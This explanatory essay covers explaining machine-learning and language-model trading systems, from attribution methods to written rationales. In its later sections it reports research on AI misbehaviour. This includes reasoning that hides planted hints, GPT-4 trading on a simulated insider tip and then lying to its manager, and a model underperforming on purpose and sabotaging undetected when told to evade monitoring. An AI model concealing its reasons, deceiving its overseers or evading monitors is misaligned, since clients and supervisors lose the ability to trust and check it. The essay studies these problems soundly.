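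The explanation also depends on the size of the neighbourhood. If the variations are spread so widely that their average volatility is 0.5, the slope for imbalance becomes 0.4 − 0.9 × 0.5 = −0.05, and imbalance appears to count slightly against buying. A wide neighbourhood gives a rough summary of the model's general behaviour, but it describes this order less well than a narrow one does.

Because LIME generates its variations at random, two runs can give different answers for the same order. With slopes as close as 0.31 and 0.3, imbalance and trend could easily swap ranks. *TRACE* (2026), a proposal for governing AI systems in use, calls this instability structural to LIME. An engineer can reduce it by generating more variations, or hide it by fixing the random seed, which makes the answer repeatable but no more accurate.

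### What would have changed the decision

A counterfactual explanation describes how the input would have to differ for the output to change. Here the system would not have bought if volatility had been above about 0.29, if imbalance had been below about 0.23, or if the trend had been below about −0.08 (a slight fall in price). Each threshold holds when the other two features are unchanged, and an engineer can confirm it by rerunning the model.

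Such statements are most useful in investigations. In the spoofing example, a manipulator added bids for 2,000 shares to a book with 1,000 shares on each side. The system buys once imbalance exceeds 0.23, which happens when total bids reach about 1,580 shares, so the manipulator needed to add only about 580 of the 2,000. Neither Shapley values nor LIME gives this minimum directly.

Nobody can act on a counterfactual about a past order book, whereas a rejected loan applicant may be able to act on being told what income would have been enough. There are also usually many counterfactuals to choose from. On the scales used here, volatility needs the smallest change, about 0.19, but the trend could need the smallest if it were measured in different units. With 1,000 overlapping features, the smallest change may also be one that no market would produce, such as a shift in one version of imbalance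 but not in the others. *TRACE* adds that counterfactuals are designed not to reveal the model's logic, which limits their value to an auditor who needs to see all of it.

### When explanations disagree

In the small model, the formula shows that the methods give different results because they measure different things. This check is not available for a large model, so an operator who gets two different results may not know whether the methods measure different things or one of them is wrong.

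Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial firms. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one explanation method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They objected when the methods named different top features, ranked them differently, or disagreed about whether a feature counted for or against the prediction. They did not mind differences in the numbers themselves, since LIME and Shapley values are on different scales.

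The researchers then compared six methods on data about reoffending, credit applications, news articles and photographs. The methods generally disagreed more about the credit data, with 20 features, than about the reoffending data, with seven. For news articles, where every word is a feature, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top words. The methods also tended to disagree at least as much about neural networks as about logistic regression. On photographs, though, LIME and one version of Shapley values agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

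None of this was trading data, but trading models have many features and are often complex, and the disagreement was usually worse under those conditions. Later evidence from finance also concerns credit and banking rather than trading. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) tested a neural network on two such datasets, rated both LIME and Shapley values as highly unstable, and therefore left them out of its main analysis.

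Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to 25 researchers and practitioners and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, the person either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or admitted to not knowing. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that researchers measure faithfulness in several ways that are not equivalent, so testing which explanation is more faithful may not resolve the conflict. A firm could at least choose its explanation method and baseline before it trades, so that nobody can pick the most convenient explanation once a trade is disputed.

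### Models that people can read

A firm can avoid much of this by trading with a model that people can read. In an influential 2019 paper, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. An explanation that matched a black box in every case would itself be a complete model, making the black box unnecessary.

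A system that learns by trial and error chooses its action in each state according to a policy. Readable policies can take the form of rules, decision trees or equations. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and lists 54 that learn a readable policy directly and another 34 that train a readable copy of an opaque one. A firm can also use a complex model only for research. *Explainable Deep Learning for Price-Trade Dynamics* (2026) uses deep networks to discover how prices and trades affect each other, with the aim of expressing the relation as a simpler formula.

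How much profit is lost by using a readable model depends on what there is to learn from the data. In the forecasting exercise that Guo and colleagues examined, which had short training periods, using a plain average lost almost nothing. Readability also depends on size, since even a linear model is hard to understand when it has 1,000 features.

### Reducing a trading agent to one comparison

Distillation means training a simple model to imitate a complex one. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli, 2025) applies it to a trading agent. The agent learned from order book data for one financial instrument, using features such as the time, prices and volumes. At each step it could buy one unit, sell one unit short or do nothing, and its reward was the gain or loss from the next price change. A large set of decision trees estimated the value of each action.

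Dispoto and colleagues recorded the agent's decisions and trained a linear model to reproduce them. Plain imitation treats every decision as equally important. In the Q-learning example, buying 500 shares had a value of 10.034 and waiting had 9.98, so a model that waited would lose little. At other moments, the wrong choice could lose most of the profit. They therefore trained the model both to match the agent's choices and to favour actions that the agent valued well above its average for that state.

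The resulting policy was close to a single rule of buying if the best bid is for more shares than the best offer and selling short if it is for fewer. This is much easier to understand than the original agent, in which most features had appeared to be important. The researchers call the copy's profit "satisfactory" compared with the agent's. They show both in a chart, averaged over six training runs, but don't report how much lower the copy's profit was.

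The experiment was also easier than real trading because it had no transaction costs, and the researchers describe the rule as profitable only without them. If the best bid is €20.00 and the best offer €20.01, buying one share and immediately selling it loses a cent, but the reward did not include this loss. Without costs, the agent also had little reason to plan ahead, and the researchers used only the first round of its training procedure, which is based on the immediate reward alone. An agent that had learned to spread a large order over an hour might be much harder to reduce to a line.

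Even a good copy may not explain a particular order. In the four market states in the earlier table for the small model, the comparison rule agrees with the model only at 10:31:07, when both buy. In the two volatile states with an imbalance of 0.5, the rule buys and the model does not. In the remaining state, which has no imbalance, the model buys and the rule gives no signal. These states were designed to be awkward, so the rule would do better on ordinary ones. But even when both buy, the rule leaves out the calm market, without which the model would not have bought. If the firm traded on the distilled rule itself, the explanation would be exact, but the simplification might reduce the firm's profit.

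### Tracing computations inside language models

Attribution shows which inputs matter but not how the model processes them. Mechanistic interpretability is used to try to determine how, by examining a neural network's internal calculations. For language models, it also avoids relying on the model's own account, which can be wrong. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025), for example, two models asked about financial data described a feature as raising their output when Shapley values indicated the opposite effect.

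Tatsat and Shater (2025) applied several of these techniques to financial text in *Beyond the Black Box*. Both work at Barclays but write in a personal capacity. They describe their paper as, to their knowledge, the first such application in finance, but *Mechanistic interpretability of large language models* (2024) had already applied the approach to financial services.

The first test used GPT-2, an early language model, and an unfinished sentence saying that the share price of a company with good earnings "will likely". GPT-2 processes text in successive layers, and researchers can convert each layer's intermediate result into a guess at the next word. On average, the early layers favoured "fall" over "rise", and the later ones increasingly favoured "rise". When the sentence mentioned a risk of recession instead, the model's predictions shifted towards "fall" and "decline".

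To find which parts of the network were responsible, Tatsat and Shater ran it on pairs of correct and altered sentences about topics such as revenue, debt and interest rates. They copied internal values from the correct run into the altered one, a piece at a time, and measured how much each copy restored the right answer. Some components in layers 8 and 10 helped strongly, while some in layer 9 had the opposite effect. Changing a component and seeing the answer change is better evidence that the component has a causal role than observation alone.

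Researchers applied a sparse autoencoder to Google's Gemma-2B model. This is a second network that rewrites the model's internal values as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features match a recognisable topic, and one responded to text about credit risk. When the researchers strengthened that feature while the model rated financial news, the model correctly classified 953 "very positive" items, up from 654, and mistook 36 neutral items for "somewhat positive", down from 132.

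They also trained a decision tree to predict from these features whether the share price would rise or fall after a headline. Financial terms pointed to falls, and stock symbols and market news to rises. They say they evaluated the tree with a standard accuracy measure but do not report the score, so it is unclear whether these patterns predict anything.

These tasks involved completing sentences, rating news or classifying headlines, and none involved a system that trades. Tatsat and Shater acknowledge that people cannot trace the circuits of very large models by hand, and that locating a component does not always show how a factor such as volatility influenced the final decision. To explain an actual order, someone would have to trace the computation from the news and prices to the choice of 500 shares.

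In *Understanding the Inner Workings of a State-Space Foundation Model*, Mohl, Bismuth and colleagues (2026) studied a network trained on market data instead of text. They trained it to predict the next message in the stream of orders, trades and cancellations for eight large American companies, without showing it the order book. They then tried to read order-flow imbalance, a measure of recent buying pressure, from the network's internal values. These values accounted for 59% of the variation in that measure, compared with 1% for an untrained copy of the network and 12% for a snapshot of the order book.

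To check that the network used this information, researchers pushed its internal values in the direction associated with buying pressure. The larger the push, the higher the probability the network assigned to the next message being a buy. This shows in some detail how a model can turn a stream of messages into a market quantity that traders recognise. However, the same internal values accounted for only about 4% of the variation in the price change over the next 25 messages, no more than the visible order book did.

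Realistic output does not show that a model has learned how the market works. In *Do LLMs Understand Limit Order Book Dynamics?*, Chen and Glasserman (2026) trained a language model on artificial order book data. They found that it produced valid sequences of events almost perfectly but had not learned the state of the book. These results are compatible because a network can track buying pressure without keeping an accurate record of every standing order.

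### Finding mistakes quickly

Despite these limits, attribution is now fast enough for everyday use. An exact calculation for 1,000 features would involve 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sets, but software can sample a small fraction of them, and *TRACE* describes an exact shortcut for models built from decision trees. Risk.net's *The AI explainability barrier is lowering* reports that the analysis usually takes minutes, and that even some very complex models take only hours. Daniele Bianchi, a finance professor at Queen Mary University of London, told the publication that free software had made the tools so accessible that "there are no excuses any more". He accepts that each tool is imperfect, but says that using several together can shorten the time needed to put a model into production. He also calls the choice between simple, explainable models and complex, effective ones a "false dilemma".

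He has a good case when the purpose is to find errors. In the earlier example, the price feed froze in a turbulent market, so the measured trend and volatility dropped to zero and the system bought. Compared with the moment before the freeze, the change in volatility added 0.225 to the score, the change in trend subtracted 0.06, and imbalance contributed nothing. An operator who reads that the system bought because volatility fell from 0.5 to exactly zero will check the feed. Attribution would also expose the misplaced minus sign, because it would show rising prices counting against buying. In both cases the explanation helps because a person knows enough about markets to see that the system's reason for trading is absurd.

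Researchers use attribution in this way on market data. *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026) checks order book models for problems such as one feature dominating the predictions or a feature's effect changing direction between parts of the data. The same few features ranked highest across different cryptocurrencies, and their effects had the direction that market theory predicts. This is evidence that attributions can be more stable than the credit studies suggest.

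Attribution can also help when a model begins to fail. *Reasoning Externalization for Faithful Large Language Model Narratives of Stock Return Predictions* (2026) describes a method that tracks over time how much each feature contributes to the model's errors. If the errors came mostly from the imbalance feature, for example, an operator could investigate that feature before refitting the whole model.

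### Why the relation should hold

These tools reveal little about mistakes that look sensible, such as the preference for indebted companies that a model learned from data on surviving firms. *From Economic Explanation to Performance Improvement in Machine-Learning Portfolios* (2026) similarly notes that standard importance measures show how relevant a feature was in fitting the model, but not whether its effect benefits the investor.

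Dispoto and colleagues call their distilled rule intuitive because large bids indicate that traders want to buy, which should raise the price. The distillation did not test this claim about traders, and a spoofer's bids would satisfy the rule just as well. Likewise, knowing the exact weight of each past return did not settle the dispute between Kelly and Nagel.

Evidence for such a claim has to come from the market. The suggested reason for the weight of −0.9 was that traders cancel more of their bids when prices are volatile. A firm with stored order book messages could compare how often traders cancelled bids in calm and volatile periods. If cancellations were much more common in volatile periods, the firm would have some reason to expect the relation to last, at least while traders kept behaving that way. If they were equally common, the firm would have to look for another reason. The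 result would not change the contributions for the order at 10:31:07, which are 0.1775, 0.06 and −0.0225 when measured against a calm market.

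## Whether language-model trading agents give their real reasons

A language-model trading agent writes out a reason for every order, but this may not remove the need for attribution methods. If such an agent had bought the 500 shares at 10:31:07, its log might contain "Strong results and heavy bidding point to further gains." A compliance officer could immediately understand that sentence and compare it with the news, but would find it much harder to tell whether it describes what caused the order.

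### From a prompt to an order

*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) describes a typical agent. At each step, ordinary software assembles a prompt, the text given to the model, from the agent's holdings, the latest prices, recent news and a memory (here, a record of what the agent observed on previous days). The model writes its thoughts about this material, then a target portfolio with, for example, 5% in one share and 20% in cash. Other agents fetch their own information. In *From Knowing to Doing*, the model can call six research tools before it submits a list of orders, each with a short reason.

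Software then converts the answer into trades. If the portfolio is worth €1 million and the model raises its target for a €20 share from 4% to 5%, the software has to buy €10,000 worth, or 500 shares. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of these systems, lists other details that have to be set, including the limit price, how long the order stays open and whether to split it. The model's written reason may not cover any of these details.

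The model generates both its reasons and its decision one small piece of text (a token) at a time, picking each token using probabilities calculated from the prompt and everything written so far. The reasons can therefore influence the decision only if the model writes them first. Even then, the prompt also influences the decision directly, so a company's name can make "buy" more likely without appearing in the reasons. Nothing in this process guarantees that the reasons describe how the model produced the decision. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) similarly argues that a rationale can convince readers without reflecting what produced the decision.

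Asking for reasons can also change the decision. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) tested models on risky choices, asking for no explanation, a one-sentence explanation, or a full mathematical one. Ordinary conversational models chose differently depending on the type of explanation requested. More than half of the reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer, made stable choices. A firm that adds a request for reasons to its prompt may therefore be running a different strategy from the one it tested.

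### Planted hints

Researchers can test whether a model's written reasons are faithful by planting an influence, so that they know what changed the answer. Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023. As Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026), they gave models example questions whose correct answers followed a positional pattern, or attributed an answer to an authority. The models' answers shifted accordingly, but their written reasoning did not mention the pattern or the authority.

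In 2025, researchers at Anthropic applied the method to reasoning models, with six kinds of hints in multiple-choice exam questions. When a hint changed the answer, it appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning 25% of the time and in DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer than reasoning that included it, so length and detail do not indicate faithfulness. When the researchers trained models in settings where using a hint earned more reward, the models used the hints more, but the hints appeared in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

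Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds, for 41,832 runs in total. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 of them. In those cases, the reasoning text acknowledged the hint from 39.7% of the time for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Hints that stated the user's opinion were among the least acknowledged, at 53.9%. An operator who writes in a trading agent's prompt that a share looks cheap gives it this kind of hint.

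A firm also loses most of the useful admissions if it stores only the model's final explanation. Young searched for keywords and found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the models' thinking text but only 28.6% of their final answers. He takes this to mean that the models suppress the acknowledgment, although final answers are also shorter and leave out a lot else. The percentages are uncertain, since three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

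Models can give unfaithful reasoning even without a planted hint. This matters for trading because market news rarely gives away an answer outright, as an exam hint does. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for cases where a model gave the same answer to two contradictory questions and produced a different argument each time. Models that think at length before answering were more faithful, but not entirely so.

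### Whether the order follows from the reasons

An agent's reasons can also fail to lead to its decision. Yufeng Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, studied this in poker, where software can estimate a reasonable move for comparison. When the agents had to state their move on a separate line, they made a different move in only 0.7% of decisions for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Searching the free text for phrases such as "should raise" instead gave mismatch rates of 26.4% and 22.0%, largely because the agents discussed several moves before settling on one. A firm that searched its trading logs this way would get many false alarms.

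The announced move followed less reliably from the reasoning before it. In a second test, Haiku had to write down its chance of winning the hand, the chance it needed to break even, a rule and a decision. In one case it wrote 42%, 16.7% and a rule to raise if the first number was more than five percentage points above the second, but then only matched the bet, citing the hand's "marginal strength". Wang counted 218 such mistakes in 1,928 decisions, and all but one were too cautious. In a further run, telling the model to apply its rule mechanically cut the mistake rate from 13.9% to 6.8%.

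A trading agent with the same habit might write that it buys when the probability of a rise exceeds 0.52, estimate the probability at 0.541, and then hold instead of buying. An investigator could at least use the contradiction, because it shows that the stated rule did not determine the decision.

Even when an agent's stated reasons match its orders, both may have a cause that the reasons leave out. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found that agents in simulated markets were significantly more likely to submit buy orders if their text expressed an intention to buy. The paper concludes that the reasoning translates directly into trading. But the same model produced the text and the order from the same prompt, so something in the prompt could have caused both.

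*From Knowing to Doing* tested one such cause, the company's identity, by hiding it. Apart from share codes, its agents received only prices, volumes and figures calculated from them. One model that could see the real codes recommended buying more of SH601857, the oil company PetroChina, as a "defensive blue-chip with strong downside protection". It declined to trade in all 25 test cases when the codes were hidden and the numbers left unchanged. The recommendation therefore depended on the company's identity. The word "blue-chip" is a clue to this, since the model can only have learned of the company's reputation in training, but most readers would assume that "strong downside protection" came from the price data.

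### A simulated inside tip

The best-known study of a trading agent's honesty is *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure*, by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn (2023). They had GPT-4 act as the trader at an imaginary firm in financial trouble. Its manager demanded better results and made clear that the firm disapproved of insider trading. Another trader at the firm then passed on a tip about an unannounced merger. GPT-4 traded on the tip in roughly three-quarters of the runs. In around nine out of ten of those, its report to the manager gave another reason, such as market trends, and it usually denied having inside information when the manager asked directly.

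The researchers could detect the concealment because GPT-4 also wrote private reasoning, which often mentioned the tip and the need to hide it. As in Young's tests, the earlier reasoning was more informative than the explanation written for other people.

The scenario was artificial. The researchers had searched for a situation that would produce this behaviour and put the model under heavy pressure, and GPT-4 may have continued the story in the way such stories usually go. They presented the result as a demonstration that the behaviour is possible. The rates also changed with the wording of the instructions, so they are weak evidence of how often a real trading agent would do the same. Llama 3.3, a later model from Meta, also produced deceptive reports when Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reused the scenario in 2025 to test a lie detector that reads a model's internal values.

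### The same prompt and a different order

Even an honest agent may place different orders in response to the same prompt. In *AlphaForgeBench*, Zhang, You and colleagues (2026) had six models trade Bitcoin once a day through 2025. Each day, the model received 30 days of prices and some standard indicators, and answered "buy", "hold" or "sell". Buying invested all the money, selling liquidated everything, and there were no trading costs. The researchers ran each model five times with identical settings. The table shows results for five of the models at temperature zero, where a model always picks the most probable token and should in theory repeat itself exactly.

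| Model | Average agreement among runs | Days with some disagreement | Range of returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 88% | 40% | −20% to +5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 84% | 54% | −40% to +10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78% | 66% | −30% to +10% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 77% | 88% | −40% to −10% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61% | 96% | −50% to about 0% |

The sixth model, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 85% agreement. DeepSeek's range is uncertain because the paper gives its best return as +10% in one place and +40% in another.

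Zhang and colleagues suggest two technical causes. Computers round numbers slightly differently from run to run, and some models process each token with only a few of their components, and which ones they use can also vary. These tiny differences can change a close decision, and in this experiment one changed decision moved the whole portfolio.

When an agent can make different decisions from the same inputs, this limits what any written reason can explain. Suppose two runs receive the same news and price at 10:31:07. One buys and cites strong results, while the other holds and cites the high price. The strong results may have made a purchase more likely, but they cannot explain why only one run bought. The cause may be a rounding difference, which the agent has no way of reporting.

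Rerunning a language model is a weaker check than rerunning a regression, because a language model can produce a different order even when nothing has gone wrong. Engineers could run the prompt 100 times and count the purchases, as they could with retrained versions of an ordinary model, to see whether the agent usually buys or the decision was close to a coin toss.

The software around the model also affects the decision. *TrustTrade* (2026) found that different agents often made different decisions in identical market conditions. In *When Agents Trade* (2025), a live test in several markets, the agent's design affected its behaviour more than the choice of model did.

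In one large set of tests, changing the temperature from zero to 0.7 altered the models' average Sharpe ratios by less than 0.008. Zhang and colleagues propose having a language model write a trading rule as program code, which ordinary software then executes. Each order has an exact explanation in the code, and anyone can reproduce the order. But the code does not show the model's real reasons for writing that rule and not another.

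### What trading contests measured

Live contests avoid the problem of memorized outcomes because the model trades before the outcomes are known. The most publicised is Alpha Arena, run by the company Nof1. According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, it aimed to test whether a language model can trade systematically with minimal guidance. Six models received $10,000 each and traded cryptocurrencies for just over two weeks without human intervention.

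The first season ended on 3 November 2025. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* reports final balances of $12,231 for Qwen3 Max, $10,489 for DeepSeek, $5,799 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, $5,445 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, $4,208 for Grok and $4,126 for GPT-5. Together, the models lost 29.5% of their money. GPT-5's balance implies a loss of 59%, although Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* reports 63%.

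A second contest, called season 1.5, ended in December. In a post quoted in ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament*, Nof1's founder announced that a version of Grok had won with an average gain of 12% over four competitions. He also claimed that all trades and model outputs were "100% verifiable". If that is true, outsiders can confirm what each model wrote and traded, but not whether the writing describes what caused the trades. The rankings are also weak evidence of skill, because two weeks is a very short record and Zhang and colleagues consider live tests with a single run per model unreliable.

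In LiveTradeBench, 21 models managed simulated portfolios at live prices for 50 trading days, from 18 August to 24 October 2025. Every model made money when choosing among 15 US stocks and cash, with returns between 1.78% and 6.25%. On Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, 17 of the 21 lost money, and the worst lost 57.62%. GPT-4.1 had the highest return on stocks but lost 33.69% on Polymarket.

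Yu and colleagues had another language model record whether each of the agents' explanations mentioned news, past prices or current holdings. News came up most often, but what the agents wrote about may differ from what led to their orders. The researchers also tested whether the agents were merely guessing, by recalculating returns as if each decision had taken effect several days late. Returns on the bets got about 2% worse as the delay grew, but a two-day delay slightly improved the returns on shares. The researchers conclude that the agents were responding to current information, though the evidence for this is much stronger for the bets than for the shares.

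Longer tests have to use past data. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (2025) introduced FINSABER, which backtests language-model strategies in the same way as rule-based and reinforcement-learning ones. *From Knowing to Doing* tested ten models on Chinese shares over 548 trading days, from January 2024 to April 2026, with names and dates hidden. Their returns came mostly from movements of the whole market and from broad styles, such as favouring volatile shares. Picking individual shares added about nothing to one model's returns and reduced those of the other nine. So even if the agents gave their real reasons for choosing particular shares, those reasons were not good ones on average.

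Better arguments do not necessarily improve returns. In *Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading* (2026), several models debated how to invest a portfolio. Long, unrestricted debates could lower returns because the models drifted into agreement, even when their reasoning received the highest possible score for quality.

### When written reasons are useful evidence

Incomplete reasons can still help people predict or detect what an agent does. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests whether a model's explanation of one answer helps a reader predict the model's answers to altered questions. It finds that the explanation usually does, though about 7% of explanations from leading models and about 15% from small ones were highly misleading. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a person earned more than $50,000 and gave occupation as the main reason. When the researchers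 changed the person's race and marital status but not the occupation, the model reversed its prediction.

For an investigator, a suspicious reason is stronger evidence than an innocent one. Suppose an agent uses confidential information for 10% of its orders, mentions it in 40% of those cases and never mentions it otherwise. If the reasoning for an order mentions the information, the agent certainly used it. If the reasoning does not mention it, the probability that the agent used it falls only from 10% to 6.25%. With a mention rate of 90%, it would fall to 1.1%. Mention rates of 40% and 90% are close to the lowest and highest in Young's study, so how much an investigator can infer from the absence of a mention depends heavily on the model.

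The newest models may give their real reasons less often. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its reasoning text and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the accompanying technical document, which calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

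OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra violates safety and security restrictions less often overall. It also found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text, and infers that evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. If so, written reasoning should be most informative when an agent cannot reach its decision without it, such as a decision that combines several company reports. It should be less informative for a decision like buying after a good headline, which probably doesn't require much written reasoning.

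A firm can measure how much its agent's decisions depend on the reasoning the agent writes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes or reworded it, then checked whether the answers changed. The models relied heavily on the written reasoning on some tasks and mostly ignored it on others. Larger and more capable models produced less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks. In the trading example, an engineer could change "strong results" to "weak results" in the agent's reasoning and let it finish. If the agent still buys, the order depended little on that sentence.

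Checking whether a language-model trading agent gives its real reasons requires access to its full reasoning, which many commercial models hide. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) describes a simulated market in which the full reasoning was available for only one of the models. As that model's agents went from improving their quotes in small steps to accepting a trade, their reasoning contained less about protecting profit margins and more about urgency. The paper treats this as suggestive and does not claim that urgency caused the trades.

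Engineers can also test a reason by removing critical evidence it cites, because a faithful system should then revise its explanation. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) applies this test to a system that assesses possible money laundering. Adding checks on what would change each decision raised the system's score from 0.57 to 0.76.

An operator who saved the prompt for the purchase at 10:31:07 and still has the same version of the model could run that prompt 100 times with the headline about strong results and 100 times without it. If the agent bought 90 times with the headline and 30 times without, the headline clearly mattered, whether or not the agent mentioned it in its reasons. A difference of 62 to 58 could easily be due to chance, and a single rerun without the headline would show almost nothing.

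## Running a trading system that cannot be fully explained

An operator can rerun a prompt 200 times to investigate one purchase, but no firm can do this for every order its systems send in a day, so most orders will never get their own explanation. Operators who accept this usually defend the strategy as a whole. They argue that no single order needs its own reason if thousands of similar orders should make money on average, just as an insurer can sell a fire policy without knowing whether the house will burn down.

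### The insurer's argument

Suppose an insurer covers 100,000 houses for €500 a year each. One house in 1,000 burns down each year, at a cost of €400,000. The insurer expects 100 fires a year and its premiums cover 125, so if fires are independent, it loses money less than once in a century. The insurer can't predict which houses will burn, but each policy is still a reasonable sale, because the premium is higher than the expected claim of €400.

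Suppose a trading system's orders earn €2 each on average, with a standard deviation of €50. A single order is almost as likely to lose money as to make it, but 10,000 independent orders should earn €20,000 in total, with a standard deviation of €5,000. Such a series would lose money only about once in 30,000 times.

An operator who has a well-supported average could use it to justify an order that nobody can explain, because the average is part of the information available when the system places the order. This justification works only if the average is sound, the market keeps behaving much as it did, and the order is of the kind that the firm tested.

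Insurers estimate fire risk from long records that include the houses that burned. A trading firm's figure of €2 may come from the best of a thousand backtests, in which case much or all of it may be luck.

### When many orders fail together

House fires are roughly independent, but a storm damages thousands of houses at once. Orders can also lose money together. If the results of the 10,000 orders have a pairwise correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation of the total rises from €5,000 to about €50,000. The chance of an overall loss rises from 1 in 30,000 to about 35%, although the expected profit is still €2 per order.

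Gensler and Bailey argue in *Deep Learning and Financial Stability* (2020) that wide use of deep learning could make financial firms more uniform and more closely connected. One reason, quoted by MIT Sloan, is that models built on the same datasets tend to make predictions that "proceed in lockstep". A firm that tested its strategy before its rivals adopted similar models would not see this effect in its own records.

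Those records also contain few crises. Danielsson (2025), in *AI and financial stability*, estimates that financial crises occur once in 43 years and notes that almost all market data comes from ordinary conditions. He adds that there is no data on how large trades affect liquidity, meaning how easily others can trade without moving the price. According to the OECD's *Artificial intelligence machine learning big data in finance* (2021), such models are usable only in stable markets because their training data lacks extreme events. The report cites a survey in which about 35% of UK banks said their machine-learning models had performed worse during the pandemic, though the banks were not reporting on trading systems specifically.

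The OECD expects reinforcement learning to cope better with crises because developers can train a system on simulated ones, but that depends on the simulations including something like the next crisis.

### Which trades count as similar

Suppose a strategy won 53% of its 10,000 test trades, with a win rate of 53.5% on the 9,500 trades in calm markets and 43.5% on the 500 in volatile ones. For an order placed in a volatile market, the 43.5% win rate is a better guide than the overall 53%.

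Insurers deal with the same problem by charging more for houses with thatched roofs, which they can do because they know that the type of roof affects the risk. The operator of an unreadable model may not know which differences between orders matter, and can't check them all, because even ten yes-or-no conditions would divide the 10,000 trades into 1,024 groups, with fewer than ten trades in each on average.

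Some orders are unlike any trades in the backtest. A backtest on clean data contains no trades like the purchase caused by the frozen price feed, so its average result is not evidence about that purchase.

### A question about one order

Suppose the company whose shares the system bought at 10:31:07 collapses a week later, and a client asks why the fund owned the shares. The operator answers that the strategy earns €2 per order on average. This may be true, but the operator could say the same about every order the system has sent, including those caused by a fault, so the answer can't help the client or a supervisor tell a sensible order from a malfunction. Similarly, an insurer can use an average to justify selling a fire policy, but to refuse a claim it has to give a reason specific to that house and that fire.

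A firm that knows it can't fully explain its trading system may tell its clients that the model is a black box, hold extra capital against errors and watch the system closely. These are signs of a responsible firm, but none of them is a reason for buying a particular company's shares.

*The Massive Hedge Fund Betting on AI* (Satariano and Kumar, Bloomberg, 2017) describes how engineers at the British fund manager Man Group built a machine-learning system that did well in simulations but whose trades they could not explain. The chief executive, Luke Ellis, worried about what the firm would tell clients if the system lost money, and the firm held it back. The firm later gave the system a small amount of money to trade and increased its role as the results came in. By 2015, artificial intelligence was contributing roughly half the profits of one of the firm's largest funds.

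Starting with small sums was sensible, because selection inflates backtests but not live results. The live trades gave Man Group better evidence about the strategy, but not the answer Ellis had wanted for a client who asks about a particular loss. This is also a success story, and firms have less reason to tell journalists about opaque systems that failed.

### Judging a system by its output

Most firms in the AFM's inquiry were not much concerned about explainability. They told the AFM that people should judge a trading algorithm by its orders, trades and cancellations, however it produced them, and that monitoring these was enough. They saw no difference here between algorithms with machine learning and those without.

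The AFM replied that if an algorithm seems to cause disorderly trading, the firm should be able to explain the algorithm's behaviour, because otherwise nobody can judge whether the trading was legitimate. Suppose a system bids for 2,000 shares, sells 500, and cancels the bids half a second later. A spoofer would send these messages to the exchange, but an honest market maker might send identical ones if its forecast changed. The cancellation has an innocent explanation if the firm's records show that the system's estimated probability of a price rise fell from 0.54 to 0.47 during that half second, but the firm has more to explain if the forecast did not change.

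The firms also said that their surveillance would detect any misconduct and let them act on it immediately. The AFM answered that they must still make sure beforehand that their algorithms behave properly. Yet it accepted that a model may be too complex for anyone to predict its behaviour by studying it, so its output may be the only evidence available. Both sides therefore rely on output, but the AFM wants firms to examine it in tests before trading starts and to have an explanation ready when something goes wrong.

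The AFM quotes a proposal, which it credits to Gensler and Bailey, that supervisors look less at how a firm documented its model and more at how the model behaves, for instance through adversarial stress tests. FinTech Global (2021) attributes nearly the same words to the OECD. The proposal goes beyond what the firms had in mind, because monitoring live orders shows only what a system has already done, while a stress test can show a supervisor what it would do in a market that has not yet occurred.

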